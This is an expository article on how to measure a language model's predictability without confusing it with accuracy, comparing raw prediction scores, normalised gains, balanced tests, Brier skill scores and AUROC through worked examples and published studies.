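# Separating predictability from accuracy when comparing language models

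## Why an accurate model looks predictable

A language model's predictability is how well an observer can tell in advance what text it will produce. Researchers measure it to find out whether people understand the models they use, whether a model's explanations of its own answers are useful, and whether models get easier or harder to predict as they improve.

In a typical test of predictability, one model, the target, answers a set of questions. A predictor, which may be a person, a program or another model, sees the same questions and forecasts the target's answers. Most question sets come with an answer key, which lists the answers that the test's makers count as correct. The target's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test on 18 target models, including members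 of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A target judged, for example, whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Five predictor models saw the verdict and forecast what the same target would conclude about a similar patient, with at most two details changed. They made these forecasts both with and without the target's explanation of its first verdict. The improvement with the explanation, rescaled into a "normalised gain", measured how much it helped them predict the target.

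Accuracy distorts tests of how predictable a model is, because someone who can solve the questions can predict most of a good model's answers. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su et al., 2023), a benchmark for methods of explaining models, gives the example of calculus. If a model usually gets calculus questions right, a calculus lesson will help a reader predict its answers, even though the lesson contains no information about the model. The benchmark therefore uses questions with no objectively right answer, such as moral dilemmas. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model "simulatable" when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. It keeps questions with right answers, but balances the test between those the model got right and those it got wrong.

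### Naming the answer, forecasting success, repeating the answer

Part of the difficulty is that "predictability" can mean several things, and a model can be predictable in one sense but not another. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), people did two tasks with a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. They predicted the model's exact answer in one task and only whether its answer would be right in the other.

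Naming the model's exact answer is harder, and familiarity with the particular model helps. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues found in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) that people new to the model named its answer 21.27% of the time, while people who had first practised on 50 photographs with feedback did so 51.11% of the time. Some of what they learned had little to do with the photographs. The model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it tended to answer "What time is it?" with something like "daytime" rather than a clock time.

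"Predictable" can also mean that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, which can be measured without a predictor or an answer key. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run may end in a different answer. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, define "rerun consistency" as the probability that another run produces the same answer, and they estimate it by running the model ten times on each question. A model that gives the same wrong answer on all ten runs is as consistent as one that gives the right answer on all ten. Consistency also limits how accurately anyone can predict the model's answer. If a model gives its most frequent answer to a question on 70% of runs, a predictor who must commit to one answer will be right at most 70% of the time in the long run.

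Authors disagree about which of these to call "predictability". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies repeatability as "consistency" and uses "predictability" only for whether a system's stated confidence matches its actual success. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the term for anticipating whether an output will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable, and explicitly excludes anticipating what the output will be. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is predictable without contradicting each other. The confusion between predictability and accuracy is easiest to see and measure when the task is to predict a model's exact answer.

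### The raw prediction score

The simplest measure is the raw prediction score, P: the share of questions on which the predictor names the target's actual answer. It breaks down into parts with a little counting. Suppose a test has N questions and the target's accuracy is a. The target then answers a·N questions correctly. Let h, the hit rate on correct answers, be the share of those answers that the predictor forecast; this gives a·N·h hits. The target answers the other (1 − a)·N questions wrongly. Let w, the hit rate on errors, be the share of those wrong answers that the predictor named exactly; this gives (1 − a)·N·w hits. Adding the two and dividing by N yields

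P = a·h + (1 − a)·w

The raw score is a weighted average of the predictor's success on the target's correct answers and its success on the target's errors, where the weights are the target's accuracy and error rate.

A key-copying predictor always forecasts the answer in the key and has no information about the target. Its forecast matches whenever the target is right, so h = 1, and misses whenever the target is wrong, so w = 0. Its score is therefore a·1 + (1 − a)·0 = a, which is 0.90 for a model with 90% accuracy.

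Real predictors can come close to this. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast how smaller classifiers would label texts. On film reviews, labelled either positive or negative, the forecasts matched the correct label nearly 100% of the time, whether or not the predictor had read explanations of the classifier's behaviour. Telling the predictor that its job was to simulate another model generally lowered its scores. Most likely, the predictors were classifying the reviews themselves and submitting the result as a forecast.

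An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Models A and B answer the same 1,000 four-option questions. Model A has an accuracy of 0.9, and its predictor has h = 0.97 and w = 0.20. Model B has an accuracy of 0.6, and its predictor has h = 0.90 and w = 0.60.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 600 |
| Correct answers the predictor forecast | 873 | 540 |
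| Errors | 100 | 400 |
| Errors the predictor named exactly | 20 | 240 |
| Raw prediction score P | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Score of the key-copying predictor | 0.900 | 0.600 |

On the raw score, A looks much more predictable than B, but A's predictor does worse than copying the answer key. It gains 20 questions over the key by correctly predicting A's wrong answers and loses 27 by predicting errors that A didn't make, so it finishes seven questions behind. B's predictor can predict most of B's wrong answers. It gains 240 questions this way and loses 60 by predicting errors that B didn't make, so it finishes 180 questions ahead of the key.

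This happens because errors carry only a tenth of the total weight in the formula at 90% accuracy. With its hit rate on correct answers unchanged, A's predictor would score 0.973 if it forecast all of A's errors and 0.873 if it forecast none. Its ability to forecast errors can therefore change its score by at most 0.10, or by 0.01 at 99% accuracy. The same weighting can make P rise with accuracy even when the predictor gets no better at forecasting either correct answers or errors. If a developer raises a model's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 while a predictor's hit rates stay fixed at h = 0.90 and w = 0.30, P climbs from 0.66 to 0.84.

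Higher accuracy also inflates agreement between two models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors will both be right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% for two models with 50% accuracy.

Even w alone may not be a clean measure of what a predictor knows about the target. Poché and colleagues also tested predictors that saw only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, with no examples of the target's behaviour. The target was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half, and on several datasets these predictors still scored above 0.7. With a = 0.5, the formula requires w to be above 0.4 for such a score, even if h = 1. The predictors therefore matched more than two fifths of the target's errors on those datasets. Presumably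 many texts that misled the target also misled the predictors.

### Whether a model errs and what it says when it does

A predictor can try to forecast both the occurrence of an error (whether the target will answer a given question wrong) and its content (which wrong answer the target will give).

The content of an error can be easy to predict even when its occurrence is not. When asked "What color is the banana?", the photograph model often ignored the picture and answered "yellow", according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues. If a model always did this, and 19 in 20 bananas in a collection of photographs were yellow, it would be wrong on one photograph in 20. Someone who could not see the photographs could not predict which ones it would get wrong, but would know that its answer would be "yellow". Errors can also be easy to expect but have content that is hard to predict. For example, a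 small model that multiplies 12-digit numbers without a calculator might be wrong nearly every time, with a product that nobody could have predicted.

When a question has only two options, as in the questions Mayne and colleagues used, predicting that a model will be wrong also predicts which answer it will give. With four options, a predictor who knows the model will be wrong still has to choose among three answers, and a random choice will match the model's answer a third of the time.

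Forecasts of whether a model will be right have a problem similar to key-copying, because a predictor can score well on an accurate model by always saying "right". In the photograph study, people with no experience of the model forecast its success or failure correctly 59.88% of the time, while saying "right" to every question would have scored 61.52%. A predictor's knowledge of the subject also affects these forecasts. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which two language models learned to forecast whether their own and each other's answers were correct on a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Knowing the true answers helped a predictor more than being the model that gave the answers.

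### What an error forecast is worth

A person who relies on a model mostly wants to know when not to rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this decision with a game. An AI system recommends a label for an object, and the player either accepts it or works out the label independently. Accepting a right label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and declining the recommendation earns nothing. The player needs to learn the system's "error boundary", which separates the inputs it gets wrong from those it gets right, rather than its "decision boundary", which separates inputs by the system's output.

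Under these payoffs, a player who accepts all 1,000 of model A's answers earns $36 on the right ones and loses $16 on the wrong ones, for a net gain of $20. A player who foresees every error keeps the full $36. For model B, accepting everything loses $40, while foreseeing every error earns $24. With either model, a player who trusts the key-copying predictor does no better than one who accepts everything, because the predictor always forecasts that the model will be right.

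Rabanser and colleagues take from aviation and nuclear engineering the principle that a system which fails in expected ways is preferable to one which fails rarely but unpredictably. By the same sums, model B with every error foreseen ($24) does better than model A with none foreseen ($20). But if a wrong answer cost less than 12 cents, A would do better even with all its errors unforeseen. Because the result depends on the penalty, the principle is persuasive for reactors but much less so for film recommendations.

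A user may correctly predict that a model will fail on a problem and still be unable to solve it, as Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They taught people the kinds of question on which a model tends to fail. This improved people's predictions of when the model would succeed or fail, but a measure of how many problems person and model got right together did not show this benefit.

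Knowing what errors a model makes also helps users tell which answers to distrust. A user who knows that the model tends to call bananas yellow regardless of the picture can discount "yellow" but treat "green" as good evidence that the model used the picture.

### When the raw score may be enough

There is a reasonable case for not adjusting the raw score. Someone who builds a product on a model, or plans work around its answers, needs correct forecasts, whether they come from understanding the model or only from knowing how often it is right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* takes this view when it defines a system's unpredictability as the error left by the best predictor available within some budget, regardless of why that predictor succeeds. By this definition, a system that always succeeds and one that always fails are both perfectly predictable. The paper also holds that, other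 things being equal, the more predictable system is better.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a forecast built from the average behaviour of other models, without consulting the target, scored +0.53 on average across a range of behavioural tests, while the targets' own reports about themselves scored +0.04. A planner should still use the better forecast even though it contains nothing specific to the target. Some of what makes capable models easier to plan around also doesn't depend on knowing the correct answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single belief, inferred from a model's outputs, predicts the actions of the most capable models well even in new settings, and those of weaker models less well.

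How widely this case applies depends on whether the planner has the answer key. Benchmarks come with one, but people often ask a model questions they cannot answer themselves. They cannot forecast its answers to those questions by copying a key, so a raw score from a benchmark overstates how well they will anticipate the model. When the planner does have the key, the raw score fairly measures how often the forecasts will be correct. Even then, on model A's 1,000 questions, the planner would forecast slightly better by using the key instead of the predictor.

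## Comparing a predictor with one that only knows the right answers

The key-copying predictor knows nothing about the target, so it is a useful standard for judging other predictors. Subtracting its score from the raw prediction score is not quite enough, because the room for improvement depends on the target. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a perfect predictor beats the key by only 0.10. If the model is right on 60%, a perfect predictor beats it by 0.40. Dividing by this room gives the normalised gain:

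normalised gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the score of a simple forecaster, here the key-copying predictor. A perfect predictor has a gain of 1, one that matches the baseline has a gain of 0, and one that does worse has a negative gain. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form, with chance agreement as the baseline.

For the invented models A and B, whose accuracies are 0.9 and 0.6, the predictors' gains over the key are:

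A: (0.893 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −0.07

B: (0.780 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.45

A looks more predictable on raw scores, but B ranks higher on gain. B's predictor closes 45% of the gap between the key's score and a perfect score, while A's predictor scores slightly below the key.

### Why the gain still depends on accuracy

Putting P = a·h + (1 − a)·w into the formula, with a as the baseline, gives

normalised gain = w − [a / (1 − a)] · (1 − h)

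This is the predictor's hit rate on errors, minus a deduction for correct answers it failed to forecast. The multiplier a / (1 − a) is the number of correct answers the target gives for each error, which is 9 for model A and 1.5 for model B. A's gain is 0.20 − 9 × 0.03 = −0.07, and B's is 0.60 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.45.

The multiplier grows quickly with accuracy, so the normalised gain is biased against more accurate targets, the opposite of the raw score's bias. With hit rates fixed at h = 0.90 and w = 0.30, raising the target's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the raw score but lowers the gain over the key from 0.15 to −0.60, even though the predictor is no worse at forecasting either correct answers or errors. At 99% accuracy the multiplier is 99, and a predictor that named every error exactly would lose almost its whole advantage by missing 1% of the correct answers. A fall in this gain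 from one generation of models to the next is therefore weak evidence that errors have become harder to predict.

The small denominator also makes the gain noisy. On a test of 1,000 questions, one more successful forecast raises the gain by 0.0025 for B, by 0.01 for A, and by 0.1 for a model with 99% accuracy, which makes only ten errors. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is about 0.03 for B's gain and 0.07 for A's. A's gain of −0.07 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and measuring it as precisely as B's would take nearly 5,000 questions.

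### Which baseline to subtract

A predictor can score higher than the answer key without any information about the target. Suppose the target and the predictor would both answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The predictor forecasts "Sydney" because that is its own answer, and the correct forecast counts as a gain over the key. Subtracting the key's score removes the target's correct answers from the comparison but leaves in the mistakes that the two models share.

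Using the predictor's own answers as the baseline removes these as well. Researchers ask the predictor to answer the questions itself, then score its answers as forecasts of the target's. If B's predictor, answering for itself, agrees with B on 700 of the 1,000 questions, its gain drops from 0.45 to (0.78 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.27. This baseline also works for questions that have no answer key. But it changes with the predictor, so two predictors with the same raw score can have different gains. It may also subtract too much, because a predictor may have learned from experience that the target shares its misconceptions, and the baseline removes that knowledge from the gain.

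In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models to predict properties of their own outputs, such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence would be even. The baseline was to always guess the target model's most common answer. If a model gives even numbers 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time without reading the sequences, so Binder and colleagues counted any score no better than this as a failure. Before special training, the models scored about the same as this baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. It then beat the baseline for some properties but not for others, such as the third word of an output.

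Subtracting the most common answer removes habits that hold whatever the question is, such as the photograph model's "no" to questions about rain. Knowledge of these habits is knowledge about the target, which an answer key doesn't contain. It should be kept if the test is meant to show whether people know the model at all, and subtracted if the test is meant to show whether they can predict how its answers vary between questions. The choice matters little on multiple-choice tests with shuffled options, since a competent model picks each letter about equally often, but it can matter a great deal on yes-or-no questions.

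### Normalized Simulatability Gain

The most extensive use of a normalised gain so far compares predictors with themselves. Mayne and colleagues took as their baseline the same predictor without the target's explanation. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The test had 7,000 pairs of similar questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The predictors were five smaller or cheaper models, and the scores below are averages over all five.

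| Target | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 8.1 | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 10.0 | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 7.5 | 26.8% |
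| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 9.3 | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Across all 18 targets, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Among the six Qwen 3 models, NSG rose with every increase in size. The proprietary models showed no clear trend, with Claude Sonnet scoring higher than the larger Claude Opus, and Gemini Flash higher than Gemini Pro. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability.

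This is weak evidence about whether large models are predictable overall, because NSG measures only what the explanation adds. If a model were already easy to predict from its previous answer, an explanation could add little. The baseline also has little to do with the answer key. The targets were right on only 39% to 67% of the questions that had a key, averaged over six datasets, so copying the key would have predicted their answers poorly. The predictors probably did better by judging the cases much as the targets did, and by using the target's answer to the first question in each pair. They could do both with or without the explanation, so the subtraction largely removes the effect.

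Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG becomes unstable when predictors already do well without explanations. In their study, the denominators of NSG were between 0.25 and 0.36, and its 95% confidence intervals were 4 to 5.5 percentage points wide. If the predictors had been right 95% of the time without explanations, the same uncertainty in the raw accuracy gain would have made the interval about 30 points wide.

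Another problem is that the formula assumes a perfect score is possible, which it isn't when the target's answers vary from run to run. For two targets, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and estimated the NSG of a predictor that always forecast the target's most likely answer. It would be 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were nearly equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but they were 46% and 38% of what was achievable.

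#### How much depends on the comparison

The same explanations can look more or less useful depending on the predictor. Qwen 3 32B, the weakest of the five predictors, was right 65.0% of the time without explanations and gained 11.9 points from them. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, started at 79.4% and gained 4.8. The gap narrows but remains when the gains are measured as shares of the possible improvement, at 34% and 23%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar difference on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of factual reasoning, where explanations improved a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows the same two-phase procedure, with one prediction before the explanation and one after. Gains from such studies are comparable only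 when the predictors are the same.

Changing what the baseline predictor sees can change how the target models rank by gain. In one variation, Mayne and colleagues hid the target's answer to the first question from the baseline predictor, leaving it only the question whose answer it had to predict. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest gain in its family under the standard baseline, now had the highest. This model chose the same option in almost every case, so a predictor did badly without seeing any of its answers and improved a lot after seeing one.

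Another variation tests more directly whether the gain comes from knowledge about the target. The researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. These explanations produced an NSG of 28.0% to 33.2%, depending on the target's family, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the target's own. The target's explanations therefore added 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage appeared in all five families and is the study's best evidence that models reveal something about themselves. But roughly nine tenths of the gain came from information that another model could also supply, such as which features of a case generally support a given answer.

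A tool for predicting a model's behaviour may add nothing when the baseline already contains the useful evidence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that an AI agent had found in models' ordinary responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Predictors had to judge whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools made predictions better than the transcript alone did, although all three had helped in earlier studies where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. The tools changed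 the predictors' forecasts, but the cases where they misled offset those where they helped.

### Balancing right and wrong answers

Researchers can also choose test questions on which the baseline fails, so that they don't have to subtract it. Hase and Bansal did this in 2020 with two classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative and was 81% accurate. The other used personal records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and was 83% accurate. On a random sample, someone who always forecast the true label would have predicted each classifier's output as often as that classifier was right.

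The tests therefore contained equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. With this mix, the classifier was right on half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so using the true label to forecast its output would succeed 50% of the time. Always forecasting "positive" would also succeed 50% of the time, so neither knowing the right answers nor guessing the most common output gives a predictor an advantage.

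Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics took part. In one version of the test they studied 16 examples of a classifier's behaviour, forecast its output on new cases, saw explanations of the original 16 examples, and then forecast the same new cases again. In the other version they forecast how the classifier would respond to an edited input, before and after seeing an explanation of its response to the original. The study collected 2,166 forecasts from 39 sittings. Before they saw explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on income.

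Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy. LIME, which lists the features that count most for and against a label, raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 points (95% interval ±8.8). A method that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points (±8.6). Several other methods had positive estimates too small to distinguish from zero. Hase and Bansal attribute the wide intervals to giving all participants the same items. This kept differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison, but meant each extra participant added less information.

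Balancing also discards most of the correct answers. A classifier with 81% accuracy makes 190 errors on 1,000 reviews, so a balanced test can use only 380 of them. But balancing is efficient when participants' time is scarcer than reviews. A random set of 32 reviews would contain about six errors, too few to judge reliably how well anyone can forecast them, while a balanced set would contain 16.

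### Reporting the two hit rates

A balanced test gives equal weight to h and w, so a predictor's score is their average. If the hit rates in the invented example carried over, A's predictor would score (0.97 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.585 and B's would score (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.75, while copying the key would score 0.50. A's predictor did slightly worse than the key on the ordinary mix of questions, but it would do better than the key on the balanced test.

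Both results can be right. Suppose that a target answers questions with two options, and that double negatives appear in 60% of the questions it gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. A predictor that forecasts an error whenever it sees a double negative has h = 0.90 and w = 0.60, which gives 0.75 on a balanced test. But if the target is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 ordinary questions, double negatives appear in 60 of the 100 it gets wrong and 90 of the 900 it gets right. The same rule now scores 0.87, while copying the key scores 0.90. To get the highest raw score, a predictor should ignore the double negatives and copy the key, which reduces its hit rate on errors to zero. The balanced test can therefore detect knowledge about the target that is too weak to improve the raw score when errors are rare.

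This is a good reason to report h and w separately instead of averaging them. A reader can then calculate the raw score for a target of any accuracy, and see whether one predictor beats another because it recognises more errors or because it raises fewer false alarms.

The calculation works only if the hit rates stay the same outside the test, and they may not. Hase and Bansal made sure their participants understood the balancing, so people expected the classifier to be wrong half the time. Someone using a model that is wrong one time in ten would forecast errors less readily, which would raise h and lower w. A balanced test is therefore better for finding out what a predictor knows than for estimating how often its forecasts will be right in ordinary use.

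Balancing also doesn't remove the effect of shared mistakes from the score, as Poché and colleagues' results showed, so a score well above 0.5 isn't enough to show that the predictor knows anything about the target.

### Keeping only the questions that surprise the predictor

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, dealt with shared mistakes by selecting questions according to the predictor's own answers. They trained target models to write out their reasoning so that a second model, the simulator, could better predict their answers to related questions. A language model wrote the related questions, and Hase and Potts kept only those that the target and the simulator answered differently. On these questions, a simulator that predicted its own answer would be wrong, so it had to rely on what it had seen of the target.

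When questions have only two options, as the researchers' did, a simulator told about the filter could be right every time by forecasting the opposite of its own answer, even with no other information about the target. The method therefore depends on not telling the simulator how the researchers chose the questions. The filter also makes the test less like ordinary use than a balanced one, because it removes every question on which the two models agree.

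For a different task, Hase and Potts kept all the questions and changed the score. They added hints to prompts, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and tested whether the simulator could tell when a hint had changed the target's answer. One set of hints changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, 35% of the time, and another set only 16% of the time. Always saying "no effect" would have been right 65% of the time on the first set and 84% on the second. To avoid rewarding that strategy, they multiplied the share of changes the simulator detected by the share of unchanged answers it correctly identified, and took the square root. A simulator that always says "no effect" detects no changes, so it scores zero.

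Applying the same calculation to h and w gives √(1 × 0) = 0 for the key-copying predictor, √(0.97 × 0.20) = 0.44 for A's predictor, and √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.73 for B's. Unlike the gain over the key, this score doesn't change with the target's accuracy as long as the hit rates stay the same.

### Questions with no right answer

ALMANACS, the benchmark by Mills and colleagues, does without an answer key by asking yes-or-no questions about matters such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and the goals of an AI system. Each question comes from a template with five blanks. A template might describe a doctor who can save either a group or one person, and the blanks would specify who they are and what would happen if they were saved. Some of the phrases that fill the blanks appear only in the test questions, so a predictor cannot rely entirely on combinations it has already seen.

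Mills and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the behavior of two small open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the target model's probability of answering "yes" to each, and estimated that probability for the new question. The score measured how far the estimates diverged from the true probabilities, so lower is better. A baseline that always gave the target's average probability scored 0.15 for one target and 0.17 for the other. GPT-4 scored 0.10 and 0.08 with the examples alone. With any of four kinds of explanation added to the examples, it scored between 0.08 and 0.10, so on average none of them reliably helped.

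This is probably not because GPT-4 can't use explanations. In a check with an artificial target that followed a simple formula, a rough description of the formula improved GPT-4's score from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights improved it to 0.16. Ten human predictors who worked on a subset of the questions also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations. The result fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

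Even a question without an official answer may have a sensible one. One of the hiring questions describes an applicant for a marketing job who has a relevant degree, a good record and a spinal injury, and asks whether the applicant would be a good fit. A predictor could reasonably expect most models to say "yes" without knowing anything about the model being predicted. The sensible answer then acts as an unwritten answer key, so a model that usually gives sensible answers looks predictable for the same reason that an accurate one does.

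Mills and colleagues provide some evidence on how common this is by comparing the two targets' answers within each template. On many templates the answers had almost no correlation, which suggests that the two models were not both following an unwritten key. On others the correlation was moderate to high. Hiring decisions were the easiest topic for GPT-4 to predict with one target and the second hardest with the other, so even there the two models did not simply follow the same common sense. The problem probably affects some templates much more than others, and subtracting the predictor's own answers would be one way to correct for it. However, no such correction can recover information about errors, because w has no meaning when questions have no right answers.

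The benchmark offers a small test of whether capable models are easier to predict when the predictor can't rely on an answer key. Mills and colleagues used a simple statistical model to forecast how language models with up to 20 billion parameters would answer questions about the risks of advanced AI. The forecasts tended to be worse for models that did better on a separate test of ethical judgement, while model size made only a small difference. A stronger predictor might have found more of a pattern in the capable models' answers, and all of these models are far weaker than current ones.

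## Forecasting whether the model will be right

When a predictor forecasts only whether the target will be right, always saying "right" is the equivalent of copying the answer key. This scores 90% on model A and 60% on model B, because those are the models' accuracies.

Low accuracy, like high accuracy, makes a model look predictable. If a model is right 10% of the time, a predictor that always says "wrong" scores 90%, and if the model is never right, the same predictor scores 100%. For a model with accuracy a, the best constant guess scores the larger of a and 1 − a. As a model improves from 10% to 90% accuracy, it therefore seems to become less predictable until it reaches 50% and more predictable afterwards, even if nobody's knowledge of the model changes.

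A respectable score can therefore mean little. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, two models forecast whether Llama 3 70B would answer questions correctly. Llama's own forecasts were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B's 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting "right" would have done as well as either. The trained predictors may still have learned something, because counting correct forecasts ignores differences in confidence. A predictor that assigns a 95% chance of success to one question and 60% to another will forecast "right" for both. For this reason, researchers usually ask for probabilities.

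### The Brier score

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is based on their mean squared error. If c is the forecast probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

A perfect score here is 1. A forecast of 0.8 loses 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Many authors leave out the "1 −", so in their version lower is better.

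Suppose a predictor knows the target's accuracy and nothing else, so it forecasts a for every question. A share a of the answers are right, and each costs (1 − a)². The remaining 1 − a are wrong, and each costs a². The average cost is

a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a)

The predictor then scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.91 for model A and 0.76 for model B, without using any information about individual questions. This score is lowest, at 0.75, when the target is right half the time, and it reaches 1 when the target is always right or always wrong.

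Dividing the mean squared error by a(1 − a) removes this advantage:

Brier skill score = 1 − (mean squared error) / [a(1 − a)]

The skill score is the normalised gain with the constant forecast as its baseline, so the constant forecast scores 0 for every target. The correction can be large. A mean squared error of 0.08 gives a Brier score of 0.92 for either model, but a skill score of only 0.11 for A and 0.67 for B.

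### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), uses only the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen question that the target got right as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen one that it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1. Any constant forecast ties on every pair and scores 0.5, whether the predictor always says "right" or always forecasts the average. If a target always fails, there are no pairs to compare and AUROC is undefined.

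The double-negative rule from the discussion of balanced tests shows how the measures differ. Double negatives appeared in 60% of the questions the target got wrong and 10% of those it got right. Suppose a predictor uses these rates and the target's accuracy to calculate the probability that the target is right on each group of questions. With a target accuracy of 0.6, it forecasts 0.20 for questions with a double negative and 0.77 for the rest. With an accuracy of 0.9, it forecasts 0.60 and 0.95.

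| | Target accuracy 0.6 | Target accuracy 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the constant forecast | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Brier score using double negatives | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Brier skill score | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The predictor uses the same clue in both cases, and it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. AUROC stays the same, while the Brier score rises with accuracy and the skill score falls. The skill score falls because the more accurate target makes fewer errors, so it gets most of the questions with double negatives right. Dividing by a(1 − a) removes the credit for a constant forecast, but it doesn't make scores fully comparable between targets of different accuracy.

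The choice of measure can reverse which of two models looks more predictable. *Generalized Correctness Models* compares eight ways of judging whether answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B are correct. All eight were right more often about Gemma but had a higher AUROC for Llama. The best method was right 83.6% of the time about Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.865, and 82.0% of the time about Llama, with an AUROC of 0.890. One of the simplest methods asked an untrained model whether the answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes". This method was right 78.9% of the time about Gemma. Gemma's accuracy was 78.8%, so always predicting "correct" would have done almost as well. The method's AUROC was still 0.707, so it carried some information about which answers were wrong. All these methods read the answer before judging it, so the results partly measure how well they could check answers.

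AUROC still depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, which the target gets right 95% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it gets right 25% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.6, and a predictor that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.86. If the target instead had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, its expected accuracy would be the same, but no predictor forecasting in advance could have an expected AUROC above 0.5. A benchmark's makers could therefore raise AUROC by adding trivial questions.

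Using the same questions for every target doesn't solve this, because different questions are hard for a better model. If the target improved to 100% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones, its accuracy would be 0.9 and the same predictor's AUROC would fall to 0.78.

### PredictaBoard

If a leaderboard ranked models only by how well people could forecast their success, a model that always fails would come first. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks pairs of a language model and an "assessor", which predicts whether the model will succeed on each question. It measures how many questions the assessor has to reject to keep the model's error rate on the rest within a chosen limit.

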